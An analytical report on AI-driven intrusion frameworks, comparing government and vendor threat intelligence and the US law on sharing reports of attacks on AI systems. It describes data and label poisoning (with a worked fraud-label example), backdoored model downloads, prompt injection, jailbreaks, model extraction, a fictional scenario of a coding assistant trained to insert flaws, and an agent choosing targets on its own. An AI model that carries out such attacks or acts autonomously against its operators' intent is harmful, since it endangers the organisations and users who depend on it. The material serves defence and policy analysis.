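CISA writes that it has responded to "numerous incidents" but does not say how many, name any victims or list any addresses, domains or file hashes. It tells defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine. For more detail, it links to the FBI, Canadian and British notices and to the reports from Google and Microsoft, with a disclaimer that it endorses no company or product.

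The disclaimer matters because the companies also sell defences. On 29 November Microsoft published Pulapaka (2026), *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception*, which promotes one of its products. A defender can use Microsoft's findings without buying anything. CISA's link is less helpful because it leads to the 6 November report, which covers one criminal group. Readers have to find the 25 November report themselves. That report adds five more groups, including Chinese and North Korean state hackers according to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon*.

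The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security analysed servers around the world that were running AI-enabled attack tools, and linked about 46% of them to ARTEX, 28% to CyberStrikeAI and 14% to PentAGI. Even a complete list of ARTEX indicators would therefore have missed more than half of these servers. The Centre also notifies organisations directly when it learns that someone is targeting them, which is probably more useful to those organisations than any public list.

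### What the FBI Flash adds

The FBI presents its Flash as a source of both techniques and indicators, and labels it TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. The Flash's main contribution is a table of the stages of an intrusion, from first reconnaissance to movement inside the network, with ATT&CK numbers for each stage. A security team can check, for each number, whether its own tools would have raised an alarm. The numbers also need checking, because the FBI misprints T1558.003 as T11558.003, and software that imports the list uncorrected would fail to match that technique.

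Some traces in the table are too common to block. For example, attackers' agents used a public service to look up the geographic location of a victim's machine, but legitimate programs use such services too. A lookup from a database server that has never made one before might still deserve attention.

The FBI also reports that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another campaign, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a data backup service, and the FBI writes that this "enabled access to" more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. Bureau of AI, summarising Microsoft, instead describes attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 accounts. Some attempts may have failed, so the number of organisations breached could be much lower.

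In some cases, attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Many news reports repeated this figure. The FBI cites a single outside source for both this figure and the ConnectWise number. Greig notes that the FBI also cites research by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems.

The notices draw on one another, so they are not independent confirmations. Canada's agency cites Microsoft for the claim that Storm-0940, a Chinese group, used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The agency also contributed to CISA's alert, which links to both the Canadian and Microsoft notices. But several of the publishers had evidence of their own. Canada's agency analysed attack servers, while CISA and Mandiant responded to incidents. The evidence that the threat exists is much stronger than the evidence for any single figure about it.

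### Do the frameworks change only speed and scale?

CISA claims that these frameworks change how fast and how widely attackers can operate, but not their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), the British agency saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September but no new weaknesses, and found that the agents relied on common security software. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* attributes the frameworks' success to persistence and the number of attempts. Microsoft writes that the six groups used ARTEX to speed up what they already did.

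The FBI's table fits this view, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because ATT&CK categories are broad. If an agent discovered a new flaw in a website and broke in through it, an analyst would still file the attack under "Exploit Public-Facing Application".

If the claim is right, familiar advice still applies, because a defence that blocks a technique works whether a person or a program attempts it. CISA accordingly recommends removing systems from the public internet, patching the most dangerous flaws first, using login methods that resist phishing, limiting each account's permissions and dividing networks into separate parts. The FBI records one success for this approach, in which security software on the victims' machines blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a network's accounts. The agents had also looked for Windows machines without that software, so attackers may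 still be able to use any machines left unprotected.

Faster attacks weaken any measure that depends on somebody reacting, though they don't make installed patches less effective. If an intrusion takes three hours instead of three weeks, an organisation that reviews its alerts each morning may find that the attackers have already finished. CISA therefore tells organisations to decide in advance who may disconnect a system, and to test disconnecting it before they need to. Thomas gives the example of a small water utility whose employee receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to switch off without cutting the water supply.

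Countershift applies the same idea on a larger scale. It runs until 1 March across all 55 FBI field offices, with experts from CISA and NSA, and aims to put the FBI in touch with victims sooner (Sanders, 2026, *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*). The initiative offers one defensive action for each of six changes in the threat, including AI-driven attacks, stolen machine credentials and compromised software updates (gHale, 2026, *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*). John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the recommendations solid but wanted money for towns that cannot afford to follow them (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative*). Other practitioners asked for detection rules that small teams could load into their existing tools.

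Several pieces of evidence count against CISA's claim. The clearest is that AI agents exploited the MONAI Label flaw in September, before any patch existed. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google has also seen an AI framework turn flaws into working attacks by itself. This does not show that the flaws were new, but turning a flaw into an attack used to require a skilled person, and many published flaws were less dangerous in practice because nobody took the trouble to exploit them.

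The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026), on an intrusion into Canadian government networks, reports the Canadian agency's warning that AI helps attackers exploit known weaknesses faster. It also describes AI models finding previously obscure flaws in widely used software.

Lower costs can also change which vulnerabilities attackers target, even if every flaw is old. An attacker who wants money will try a system if

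p × V > c,

where p is the chance of getting in, V is the value of the access and c is the cost of trying. Suppose an old supplier portal offers a 1% chance of access worth $10,000. The expected return is $100. A specialist whose time costs $500 will ignore the portal, but an agent that costs $5 to run makes it worth attacking. The FBI reports this kind of shift, towards partner portals, staff applications and forgotten older services that get less protection than a company's main products. CISA acknowledges that attackers now pursue a wider variety of paths, which sits awkwardly with its statement that their targets have not changed.

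The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes that attacks are "not yet fully autonomous" and that people still choose the targets. Unit 42's description in July of an agent that picked a new target after its operator had sent one instruction and left contradicts the Canadian Centre's account of human control. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent chose a published flaw with the highest possible severity score, which supports CISA's position on vulnerabilities.

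CISA's claim fairly describes most of the attacks reported in November, but it is too strong as a general rule. A defender who accepts it completely will patch well but may neglect measures that work against unknown flaws, such as keeping a server off the internet. By early December, Britain's NCSC had also changed its emphasis, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

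### What a poisoned or copied model's owner would lack

Operators of AI software can use some of CISA's advice directly, because these frameworks can reach a Langflow or Ray server on the public internet as easily as any other server. Poisoning and model extraction are harder to investigate than an ARTEX intrusion.

ARTEX victims had logs of the attacks, because web servers, cloud accounts and security software record much of the tool's traffic, which the FBI describes as noisy. By contrast, someone who trains a model on poisoned pictures from an expired domain may have only the log of an ordinary download, because the attacker changed the pictures on another server.

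Responders to ARTEX also had a partly shared vocabulary. CISA writes of "agentic offensive frameworks" and Canada of "AI-enabled offensive security tools", and they spell CyberStrikeAI differently, but ATT&CK numbers mean the same thing to both. ATLAS and NIST supply names for poisoning and extraction attacks, but victims would have no standard way to send the details to other defenders' tools, because STIX has no object for a dataset or a model.

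The ARTEX activity differs from data poisoning most in how much of it outsiders could see. Microsoft, Google and several governments could each see part of it, because the attackers struck many organisations that use the same cloud services and security companies. Poisoned data may also reach many developers, but security companies do not normally inspect training sets, so nobody is in a position to notice that several models have the same problem.

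A company whose model is being copied has excellent logs of the attack, because every query passes through its own service. But the queries can look like normal use, as in the campaigns to copy Claude, and each company sees only the queries sent to it. If the same attackers are also copying a rival's model through different accounts, the two companies would have to compare customer records to find out.

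## Combining government and commercial feeds in one organisation

A company that wanted indicators for ARTEX had to look beyond CISA's alert to other agencies and to companies. Combining sources like this is normal. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which network defenders used an average of 7.7 sources of threat intelligence.

A hypothetical bank has two AI systems. The first is a fraud model that scores every card payment. Each month, the bank's data scientists retrain it on past payments, which they label as fraudulent if investigators have confirmed a customer's complaint and as legitimate otherwise. The second is a customer assistant that answers questions about accounts. The bank built it with Langflow, an open-source tool with five entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and connected it to a commercial language model.

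### What the bank needs to know

The bank starts by listing its AI assets. For the fraud model, these are the labelled payments, the training code, the finished model, the server it runs on, and a small open model from Hugging Face that interprets payment descriptions. For the assistant, they are Langflow and its libraries, the keys for the commercial model, and every tool the assistant can call. Each entry includes the asset's origin, the name of the person responsible, and the version number, which staff need to tell whether a warning applies.

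Next, the bank writes down its questions:

- Is anyone exploiting a flaw in software that the assistant uses?
- Has anyone reported a model or package that the data scientists downloaded?
- How do criminals get fraudulent payments past other banks' models?

The bank could use the answers to patch a server, isolate a laptop or change its training data. A vaguer question, such as "What are the latest AI threats?", would mostly bring in reports about phishing and deepfakes, which the people running these two systems could do little about.

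### Sources, prices and sellers' interests

| Source | What the bank gets | Price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency alerts | Attackers' methods, and official support for urgent work | Free | Often late, with few indicators |
| CISA's KEV catalogue | Confirmation that attackers are using a flaw | Free | Covers only flaws with a CVE identifier |
| General commercial feeds | Addresses, domains, hashes and reports on criminal groups | About $100,000 to $650,000 a year | Little about models or training data |
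| AI-security firms | Malicious model files and new attacks on agents | Some findings are free | The firms sell the remedy |
| Reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | How attackers use AI | Free | Outsiders can check little of the evidence |

The commercial prices come from Bouwman and colleagues, who collected 38 prices from vendors' quotes and public price lists around 2020. Services that mainly aggregate other providers' feeds cost less, at $30,000 to $100,000. Prices are negotiable, and one customer had a quote cut to a tenth of the original. A team leader at one bank put the yearly cost of a threat-intelligence team at €1 million to €1.5 million, including six or seven staff and their tools.

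OpenAI and Anthropic can see what people ask their models to do, and their threat reports mainly describe accounts they closed for misuse. Google and Microsoft also run email and cloud services, so they can often follow an attack further, as Microsoft did with ARTEX. Most of these reports concern attacks carried out with AI, so they may help the bank's fraud investigators recognise a new kind of scam but contain little for the assistant's developers. Anthropic's account of the campaigns to copy Claude is an exception. The bank's fraud model can be studied in a similar way, because a criminal who tests stolen cards learns something about it from every approval or refusal.

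All the companies in the table have a commercial interest in what they publish. A firm that sells a model scanner benefits if customers fear malicious models, and an AI company chooses which cases of misuse to disclose. The bank can still use a file hash from a seller it doesn't fully trust, because it can examine any matching file itself. It should be more sceptical of a seller's claim that an attack is common.

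### Merging the records

The bank can store the information from its feeds in MISP or OpenCTI, two open-source platforms that an organisation can use separately or together. MISP, whose development CIRCL leads, stores each report as an event with its indicators attached and exchanges events with other organisations. OpenCTI stores information as linked STIX objects and has connectors that fetch data from many feeds, including MISP and the KEV catalogue. The bank uses MISP to exchange indicators and OpenCTI to link them to attackers, techniques and its own software.

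Converting a list of addresses to STIX is easy, but converting a PDF is slow because an analyst has to check what the software extracts and catch errors such as the misprinted technique number in the FBI's Flash. Details of a dataset or a prompt go into custom fields.

Duplicates are hard to remove because one company may publish a file's MD5 hash and another its SHA-256 hash, and nobody can calculate one from the other without the file. To compare feeds in *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues looked up the missing MD5 hashes on VirusTotal. In one feed of 267 hashes, they could match only three. Attackers' names cause similar trouble because each vendor invents its own. Using a public list of aliases, Bouwman and colleagues could link only about 30% of two vendors' indicators to a listed attacker.

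When the bank merges two records, it notes where each came from, so five feeds that copied the same blog post count as one source.

The bank then scores each indicator. A simple rule is

s = r × c × 2^(−a/h),

where r is its relevance to the bank's systems and c is the bank's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. Its age in days is a, and h is the number of days in which it loses half its value. Suppose a fully relevant internet address has a confidence of 0.8 and a half-life of 14 days. After 28 days, its score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A file hash with the same confidence and a half-life of two years would still score 0.78, because the contents of a malicious file do not become harmless. MISP has a similar function, which can lower an indicator's score over time and raise it again when someone reports a new sighting.

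Finally, the bank sends each record to someone who can act on it. Records about addresses go to the team that watches the network, those about Langflow flaws to the assistant's developers, and those about malicious models to the head of data science. Traffic Light Protocol labels still apply, so a TLP:AMBER+STRICT report can't go to an outside contractor who maintains the assistant.

### How much feeds overlap

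Before buying another feed, the bank wants to know how much of it would be new. Li and colleagues measure this with differential contribution, the share of feed A that is absent from feed B:

D(A,B) = |A \ B| / |A|,

where A \ B means the indicators in A but not in B.

Suppose the bank has feed A, with 50,000 indicators, and is considering feed B, with 4,000. The feeds have 1,000 indicators in common. Then D(A,B) = 49,000/50,000 = 98%, and D(B,A) = 3,000/4,000 = 75%. The bank needs the second figure, which is the share of B it lacks. Li and colleagues' formula is correct, but their advice to buyers reverses the two feeds. If B costs $120,000 a year, the bank would pay $40 for each of the 3,000 new indicators.

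Li and colleagues collected data every hour from 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file hashes, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. Their sources included public blocklists, a sharing platform run by Facebook and two paid services. The feeds varied widely in size. Among those listing machines that scan the internet for weaknesses, the largest had 425,967 addresses and the smallest had 1,572.

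Most indicators appeared in only one feed. This was true of 73% of the scanning addresses, 88% of those that attackers used to guess passwords, and more than 97% in each of the other four categories. File-hash feeds also overlapped very little. The pattern was much the same in data from 2016.

Low overlap could be good or bad news for the bank. If A covers phishing and B covers malicious software packages, each may be nearly complete and the bank should have both. If both cover the same threat, low overlap suggests that each is missing most of it. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the feeds are independent random samples of the same N indicators, then

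N ≈ |A| × |B| / |A ∩ B| = 50,000 × 4,000 / 1,000 = 200,000,

where A ∩ B means the indicators in both. The two feeds together contain 53,000 different indicators, or about 27% of the total. Real feeds are not random samples, so this is only a rough guide. Overlap alone cannot tell the bank which explanation is right.

Li and colleagues checked the coverage of scanning feeds against a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that records whoever contacts it. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. The feeds listed only about 10% of the scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. For scanning, at least, low overlap between feeds went with poor coverage.

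Expensive feeds may have the same problem. Bouwman and colleagues compared feeds from two leading vendors through an organisation that subscribed to both. For 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% for file hashes, 2.8% for addresses and 4.0% for domains. Specialisation is a weaker explanation for this low overlap because the vendors were following the same groups, although they may have seen attacks on different customers.

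Over five months, 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators were also in the second vendor's feed, but only 1.3% of the second's were in the first's. Their differential contributions, the share of each feed not found in the other, are therefore 87% and 98.7%. The vendors had 44 indicators in common, which implies totals of roughly 340 and 3,400. Adding the first feed to the second would give a customer about 290 new indicators, while adding the second to the first would give about 3,300. Because similar percentages can represent such different numbers, a buyer should look at both.

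### Errors and delays

Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses, so Li and colleagues checked the feeds for obvious mistakes. Of the 47 address feeds, 33 contained at least one address that was not reachable on the internet when it first appeared. In 13 feeds, these made up more than 1% of new entries. Some feeds may include such addresses on purpose, which probably explains why they made up 78.7% of new entries in one paid spam feed.

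Of the same 47 feeds, 21 contained addresses of popular websites. One malware feed listed GitHub's address, and a bank that automatically blocked that address would have stopped its developers from downloading Langflow updates. MISP's warning lists help avoid this by flagging addresses that belong to well-known services.

A low detection rate is harder to interpret. About 12% of the file hashes in a sample from Facebook's large malware feed had a detection from at least one antivirus product on VirusTotal. The rest may have included many false alarms, or may have been files aimed at Facebook that antivirus companies had not seen.

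Feeds also varied in speed. Most scanning feeds listed a typical address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and the slowest took almost nine days. Larger feeds were not always faster. Bouwman and colleagues found that when both paid vendors listed the same indicator, the second did so more than a month after the first on average, but they had only 44 such cases.

Both studies covered conventional indicators, and neither tested feeds of malicious models or prompts, so the bank has no good independent measurements to consult when an AI-security firm offers it a subscription.

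### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA has run a free government alternative, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since 2016. Participants receive machine-readable indicators and can contribute their own. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, audits the service regularly. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

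| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The fall after 2020 happened mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor, a cybersecurity platform that supplied 89% of the public collection. If the bank already bought that platform's data, perhaps only 11% of the public collection would be new to it.

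The quality of AIS indicators has been a problem for years. DHS OIG (2020) blamed slow progress partly on how few participants contributed. In interviews for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), government and private participants complained that most indicators came with too little context to act on. DHS OIG also could not confirm CISA's claim that the number of indicators had risen by more than 162%. Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* adds that AIS offers only "one all-inclusive feed", so the bank would have to pick out the relevant indicators itself.

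Auditors approached 135 organisations for the 2025 audit. Only ten participants gave feedback, all of them private organisations, and they found AIS useful. AIS costs CISA about $1 million a month, and CISA planned to finish assessing by June 2026 whether it was worth keeping. CISA has also been developing a successor platform that can take in commercial feeds as well as AIS. GovConWire reported a planned contract for it worth $50 million to $100 million.

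### Reviewing what proved useful

Every quarter, the bank checks what each source contributed. Suppose a $120,000 feed produces 600 alerts in a year and an analyst spends 20 minutes on each, or 200 hours in total. Six alerts turn out to point to real attacks, and other sources had already flagged four of them. The bank has spent $120,000 and five weeks of an analyst's time to detect two attacks that its other sources hadn't already flagged. That may be well worth it if detecting one of them stopped a major theft.

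Few organisations formally evaluate the threat intelligence they buy. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan, and most of them judged its value informally. They cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat, and only three mentioned price. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one paid source had "negative value" because its alarms were mostly false.

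One bank in the study had a better way to test vendors. When it faced an advanced attacker, it separately asked four vendors what they knew and compared their answers with its own evidence. One knew nothing and another was wrong. After repeating the exercise a few times, the bank kept the two that had been right.

The invented bank could test its feeds for AI threats in the same way, for example by checking whether they contain the four hashes that ReversingLabs published for malicious models in 2025. A feed that has never produced an alert about a model may contain no indicators for models. Jin, Kim and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*. They built a framework that measures the volume, timeliness, coverage and quality of STIX data, and applied it to about six million records.

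The right balance between accuracy and coverage depends on how the feed is used. Li and colleagues recommend accurate, fast feeds for automatic blocking, where a mistake disrupts the business. An analyst investigating an incident can tolerate more errors for wider coverage.

### A flaw in the agent software

External intelligence works best when the problem is a flaw in a known product. The Langflow flaw of March 2026, for example, let strangers run programs on a server. Because the bank follows Langflow's security notices, OpenCTI links the flaw to the assistant on the day it becomes public, and the developers take the server offline. A bank that relied on the KEV catalogue alone would have learned of it a week after the attacks began.

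A commercial feed might add the addresses the attackers used, but it could not show whether anyone had already broken into the bank's server. To find that out, the bank needs its own records of the programs Langflow started, the connections it made and the requests it sent with the bank's model keys. If those records have gaps, the safest course is to replace the keys and rebuild the server.

The assistant can also misbehave without any software flaw, for example by following instructions hidden in a customer's message. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs points out in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that such failures often leave no patch to install, no identifier to publish and no signature to match. In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed a confidential exchange for AI incidents and near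 misses. The exchange might eventually give the bank detection rules and tests written after other companies' failures, but the bank would still need records of its own assistant's tool calls to run them on.

### A tampered model download

Suppose a data scientist downloads what looks like an update to the model that interprets payment descriptions. The uploader's account name differs from the real developer's by one letter, and the file runs a hidden command when the data scientist loads it. Nine days later, a security company publishes the file's hash, the account name and the address of the attacker's server.

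An analyst enters the hash, account name and server address in MISP, and the bank's security tools compare them with the download records and firewall logs. The hash would not match an altered copy, but the account name or server address still might. The head of data science isolates the laptop, changes every password stored on it, and finds out which fraud models used the download.

For the nine days before the report, the bank has only its own controls. It could have blocked the attack by allowing staff to load only files whose hashes match an approved version, and by testing new files on an isolated machine. Neither measure would reliably catch a backdoor in the model's weights, because the file could pass every test and get onto the approved list. The bank could reduce that risk by testing whether small additions to a payment description cause large changes in the fraud score, although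 it might never try the attacker's trigger.

### Slow poisoning of fraud labels

Poisoned fraud labels are the hardest of the three for outsiders to warn about, because the attacker needs only ordinary accounts at the bank. Suppose the bank sees 4,000 gift-card purchases from small online shops in six months, and 400 of them, or 10%, are fraudulent. The model refuses such a purchase if it estimates the risk at 5% or more. A criminal opens 200 accounts and a small shop, and makes 20 purchases from each account over the six months. Nobody complains, so the bank labels all 4,000 as legitimate. The fraud rate in the training data is now

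400 / (4,000 + 4,000) = 5%.

After one more undisputed purchase, it falls below the limit and the criminal can start using stolen cards. The purchases may total €200,000 at €50 each, but the criminal's own shop receives the money, less card fees. A real model considers many more details than the type of shop, so the criminal would have to imitate those too.

No feed is likely to contain the shop's name, and the accounts may belong to real people with valid documents. ATLAS describes the technique and recommends keeping a history of the data, but it can't show the bank that an attack is under way. In 2025, NSA and its partners advised that slow changes are probably drift, which could lead the bank to dismiss the warning signs.

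The bank has to find the attack in its own data, and a targeted search is more likely to succeed than a random one. If the bank handles 60 million payments in six months and checks 10,000 at random, it has about a 49% chance of seeing at least one of the 4,000 planted purchases. If it notices that the fraud rate for gift cards has halved and checks ten gift-card purchases, the chance is about 99.9%. Investigators would still have to recognise a planted purchase as suspicious, perhaps because many of the accounts behind these purchases opened in the same month and used the same phone.

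The bank should also test each new model on a fixed set of confirmed frauds kept out of the training data. If the new model starts approving gift-card frauds that the old one refused, the data scientists can keep the old model in service while they look for the cause. Limiting how many training examples can come from one shop would make the attack harder, because the criminal would need more shops.

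Once the bank knows the pattern, it has intelligence that no vendor could have sold it. Other banks could search their own payments for the same shop or for similar groups of accounts. Sharing the pattern with them may carry legal risk, and the US law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information is set to expire on 11 December 2026, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

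## US channels for sharing reports of attacks on AI

A company that discovers an attack on its own model may be the only organisation that knows about it. Suppose a US company sells a coding assistant that it trained partly on public code. In one month its staff find a prompt that makes the assistant ignore its restrictions, 300 training files that contain the same odd phrase, and 2,000 accounts whose queries look like an attempt to copy the model. They want to warn the government because other developers may have downloaded the same files or have the same customers.

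### The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

In January 2025, CISA issued instructions for sharing reports of attacks on AI in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which the agency works with companies and foreign partners. CISA based it on two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented attack. The aims, listed in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, included examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and finding out what each side needs to hear from the other. In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft of the playbook.

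The playbook covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems that depend on it, or the information they hold. CISA wants to hear about suspicious activity and vulnerabilities as well as confirmed attacks. A report should explain what happened, how the company noticed and which parts of the AI system the attack affected, and include technical details that would help others recognise it. For the 300 files, the company could send the unusual phrase, the repositories that held the files, the download dates and the results of tests on any model trained on them.

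CISA can then compare the report with other information, pass a version to agencies and companies that may face the same attack, and bring the affected organisations together. The company chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit who sees its report. Everything in the playbook is voluntary for both the company and CISA, so CISA does not promise to investigate or to reply by a certain date.

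The legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (Journalists often call it "CISA 2015", which invites confusion with the agency.) For information that qualifies, the Act has these main effects:

- Nobody can successfully sue the company for sharing the information.
- The public cannot obtain the report through freedom-of-information requests.
- The company keeps its trade secrets and legal privileges.
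- Regulators cannot use the report to take action against the company's lawful activities.
- Competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law.

To qualify for these protections, the company must first remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection with the threat. To be protected from lawsuits over a report to the federal government, it must generally use the process that CISA runs for the Department of Homeland Security, such as the agency's web form or Automated Indicator Sharing. An informal message to a contact at another agency may not qualify. The Act covers only sharing and some network monitoring, so a customer who suffered losses because the coding assistant had a backdoor could still sue over the backdoor.

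### Three findings and the definition of a threat indicator

The protected information is cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting an attack. The Act defines an indicator as "information that is necessary to describe or identify" things such as malicious reconnaissance, a security vulnerability, the harm an incident caused, or "a method of defeating a security control".

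Companies may share indicators only to protect a system or its information from a vulnerability or a cybersecurity threat. A threat is, roughly, an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to damage the system's security or its information. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

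Congress wrote this text in 2015 and did not mention models, training data or prompts. The answers below are therefore interpretations that a court might disagree with.

| Finding | For treating it as an indicator | Against | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training files | They show how an attacker corrupts a model | Nobody broke in if the company downloaded them from a public site | Yes, with some doubt about public data |
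| Jailbreak prompt | It is a way of getting past a control | The control may restrict content rather than protect a system | Depends on what the prompt achieves |
| Pattern of extraction queries | It may be reconnaissance | Each query may be one the customer was allowed to send | Yes for probing, less certain for plain copying |

If an intruder had altered files in the company's own storage, the files would clearly qualify. The coding company's case is harder because the attacker may have put the files in a public repository and waited for developers to download them. But the Act counts a weakness in a process or procedure as a vulnerability if it helps someone defeat a security control, and training on unchecked downloads could be such a weakness. The First Amendment exclusion matters more for subtler poisoning. Comments praising a brand on thousands of web pages, like those in Graf and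 colleagues' experiment, might be lawful speech even if they distort a model.

Whether the Act covers a jailbreak depends largely on what the bypassed restriction is for. The Act defines a security control as one that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A prompt that makes the assistant print another customer's source code defeats such a control. Getting it to write an insulting poem may harm no system, and a user who did so on a personal account may only have broken the terms of service. Many jailbreaks that developers care about fall between these extremes, such as prompts that obtain instructions for making a weapon. The danger they pose is not to the computer system, so the Act is poorly suited to sharing them.

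The Act's description of reconnaissance includes "anomalous patterns of communications" that seem intended to collect technical information about a threat or vulnerability. Extraction queries that probe a model's internal structure fit this description fairly well. Someone who collects thousands of ordinary answers to train a rival product may not be looking for a vulnerability, and the AI company's complaint might instead be about a broken contract. The exclusion for violations of consumer terms would not necessarily apply to business customers, however, and false identities or stolen payment cards would strengthen the case for calling the extraction an attack.

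The 2,000 accounts also contain names, email addresses and the text of queries. The company would have to separate the details that identify the campaign from those of customers who happened to behave similarly. That is much more work than sharing a file hash, which normally contains no personal information.

### The law's expiry dates

Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025, and has since extended it for a few months at a time:

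- 1 October 2025: the Act lapsed as a government shutdown began.
- 12 November 2025: Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, and later moved the date to 30 September.
- 2 September 2026: a new law, Public Law 119-103, set the expiry date at 11 December. This was part of a temporary spending measure, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.
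- 8 December 2026: members of the House introduced another temporary spending bill that included an extension.

According to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, the last of these would fund the government until 19 March 2027. It was still a proposal on 8 December, and without an extension the Act would expire that Friday.

Accounts differ on how often CISA 2015 has lapsed. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) mentions the lapse during the 2025 shutdown, while *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two. Matishak writes of "a handful" of lapses in two years.

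If the Act lapses, it will still protect information shared while it was in force. Suppose the coding company reported the poisoned files on 10 December and the extraction queries on 14 December, and Congress let the Act lapse in between. Only the first report would have the Act's protection. For the second, the company's lawyers would have to look for protection in other laws and in contracts, and might well advise waiting, though the lapse would not make sharing illegal.

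The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked for one until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the main obstacle. He insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Paul is due to lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in 2027, so a longer renewal may become easier to pass. An extension would not settle whether a jailbreak is an indicator unless Congress also changed the definition.

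### The proposed AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC), which could give companies a regular place to exchange reports of attacks on AI systems. The administration assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office.

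Six months later the centre was still being planned. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a memo on how to set it up was circulating among the agencies, but he gave no completion date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes Andersen calling the memo "pre-decisional", which means that officials had not yet chosen between several options. That is the last confirmed status, and no launch appears to have been announced since.

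The administration worried about duplicating groups that companies already run, but also about creating a centre so unsatisfactory that the industry would set up its own. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that the threat to models themselves justifies a new centre. It would share intelligence in both directions between national security agencies and frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Performance tests may reveal sabotage but can miss subversion, as they can miss other backdoors.

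The main example is a fictional attack set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the passwords of engineers at an AI company, study how the company filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with material that passes the filter. The company's coding assistant then adds subtle security flaws when it recognises American software. Nobody notices for nine months. By then, banks, defence contractors and government agencies have installed code written by the assistant.

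Neither side could easily uncover such an attack alone. An intelligence agency might know that foreign officers were interested in the company's filters, but it could not see the training data. The company and other developers who had copied the same repositories could search their own data once they knew what to look for. The scenario is a stronger argument for the centre than a general appeal to share more, because it shows what each member would contribute.

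Banerjee and Aarne also describe a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then use that text to get round the model's restrictions. The case is good evidence that an outsider can get text into a commercial model's training data, but weaker evidence of hostile campaigns, because the person responsible was a researcher who made the method public. Banerjee and Aarne go too far in suggesting that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size, because the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters.

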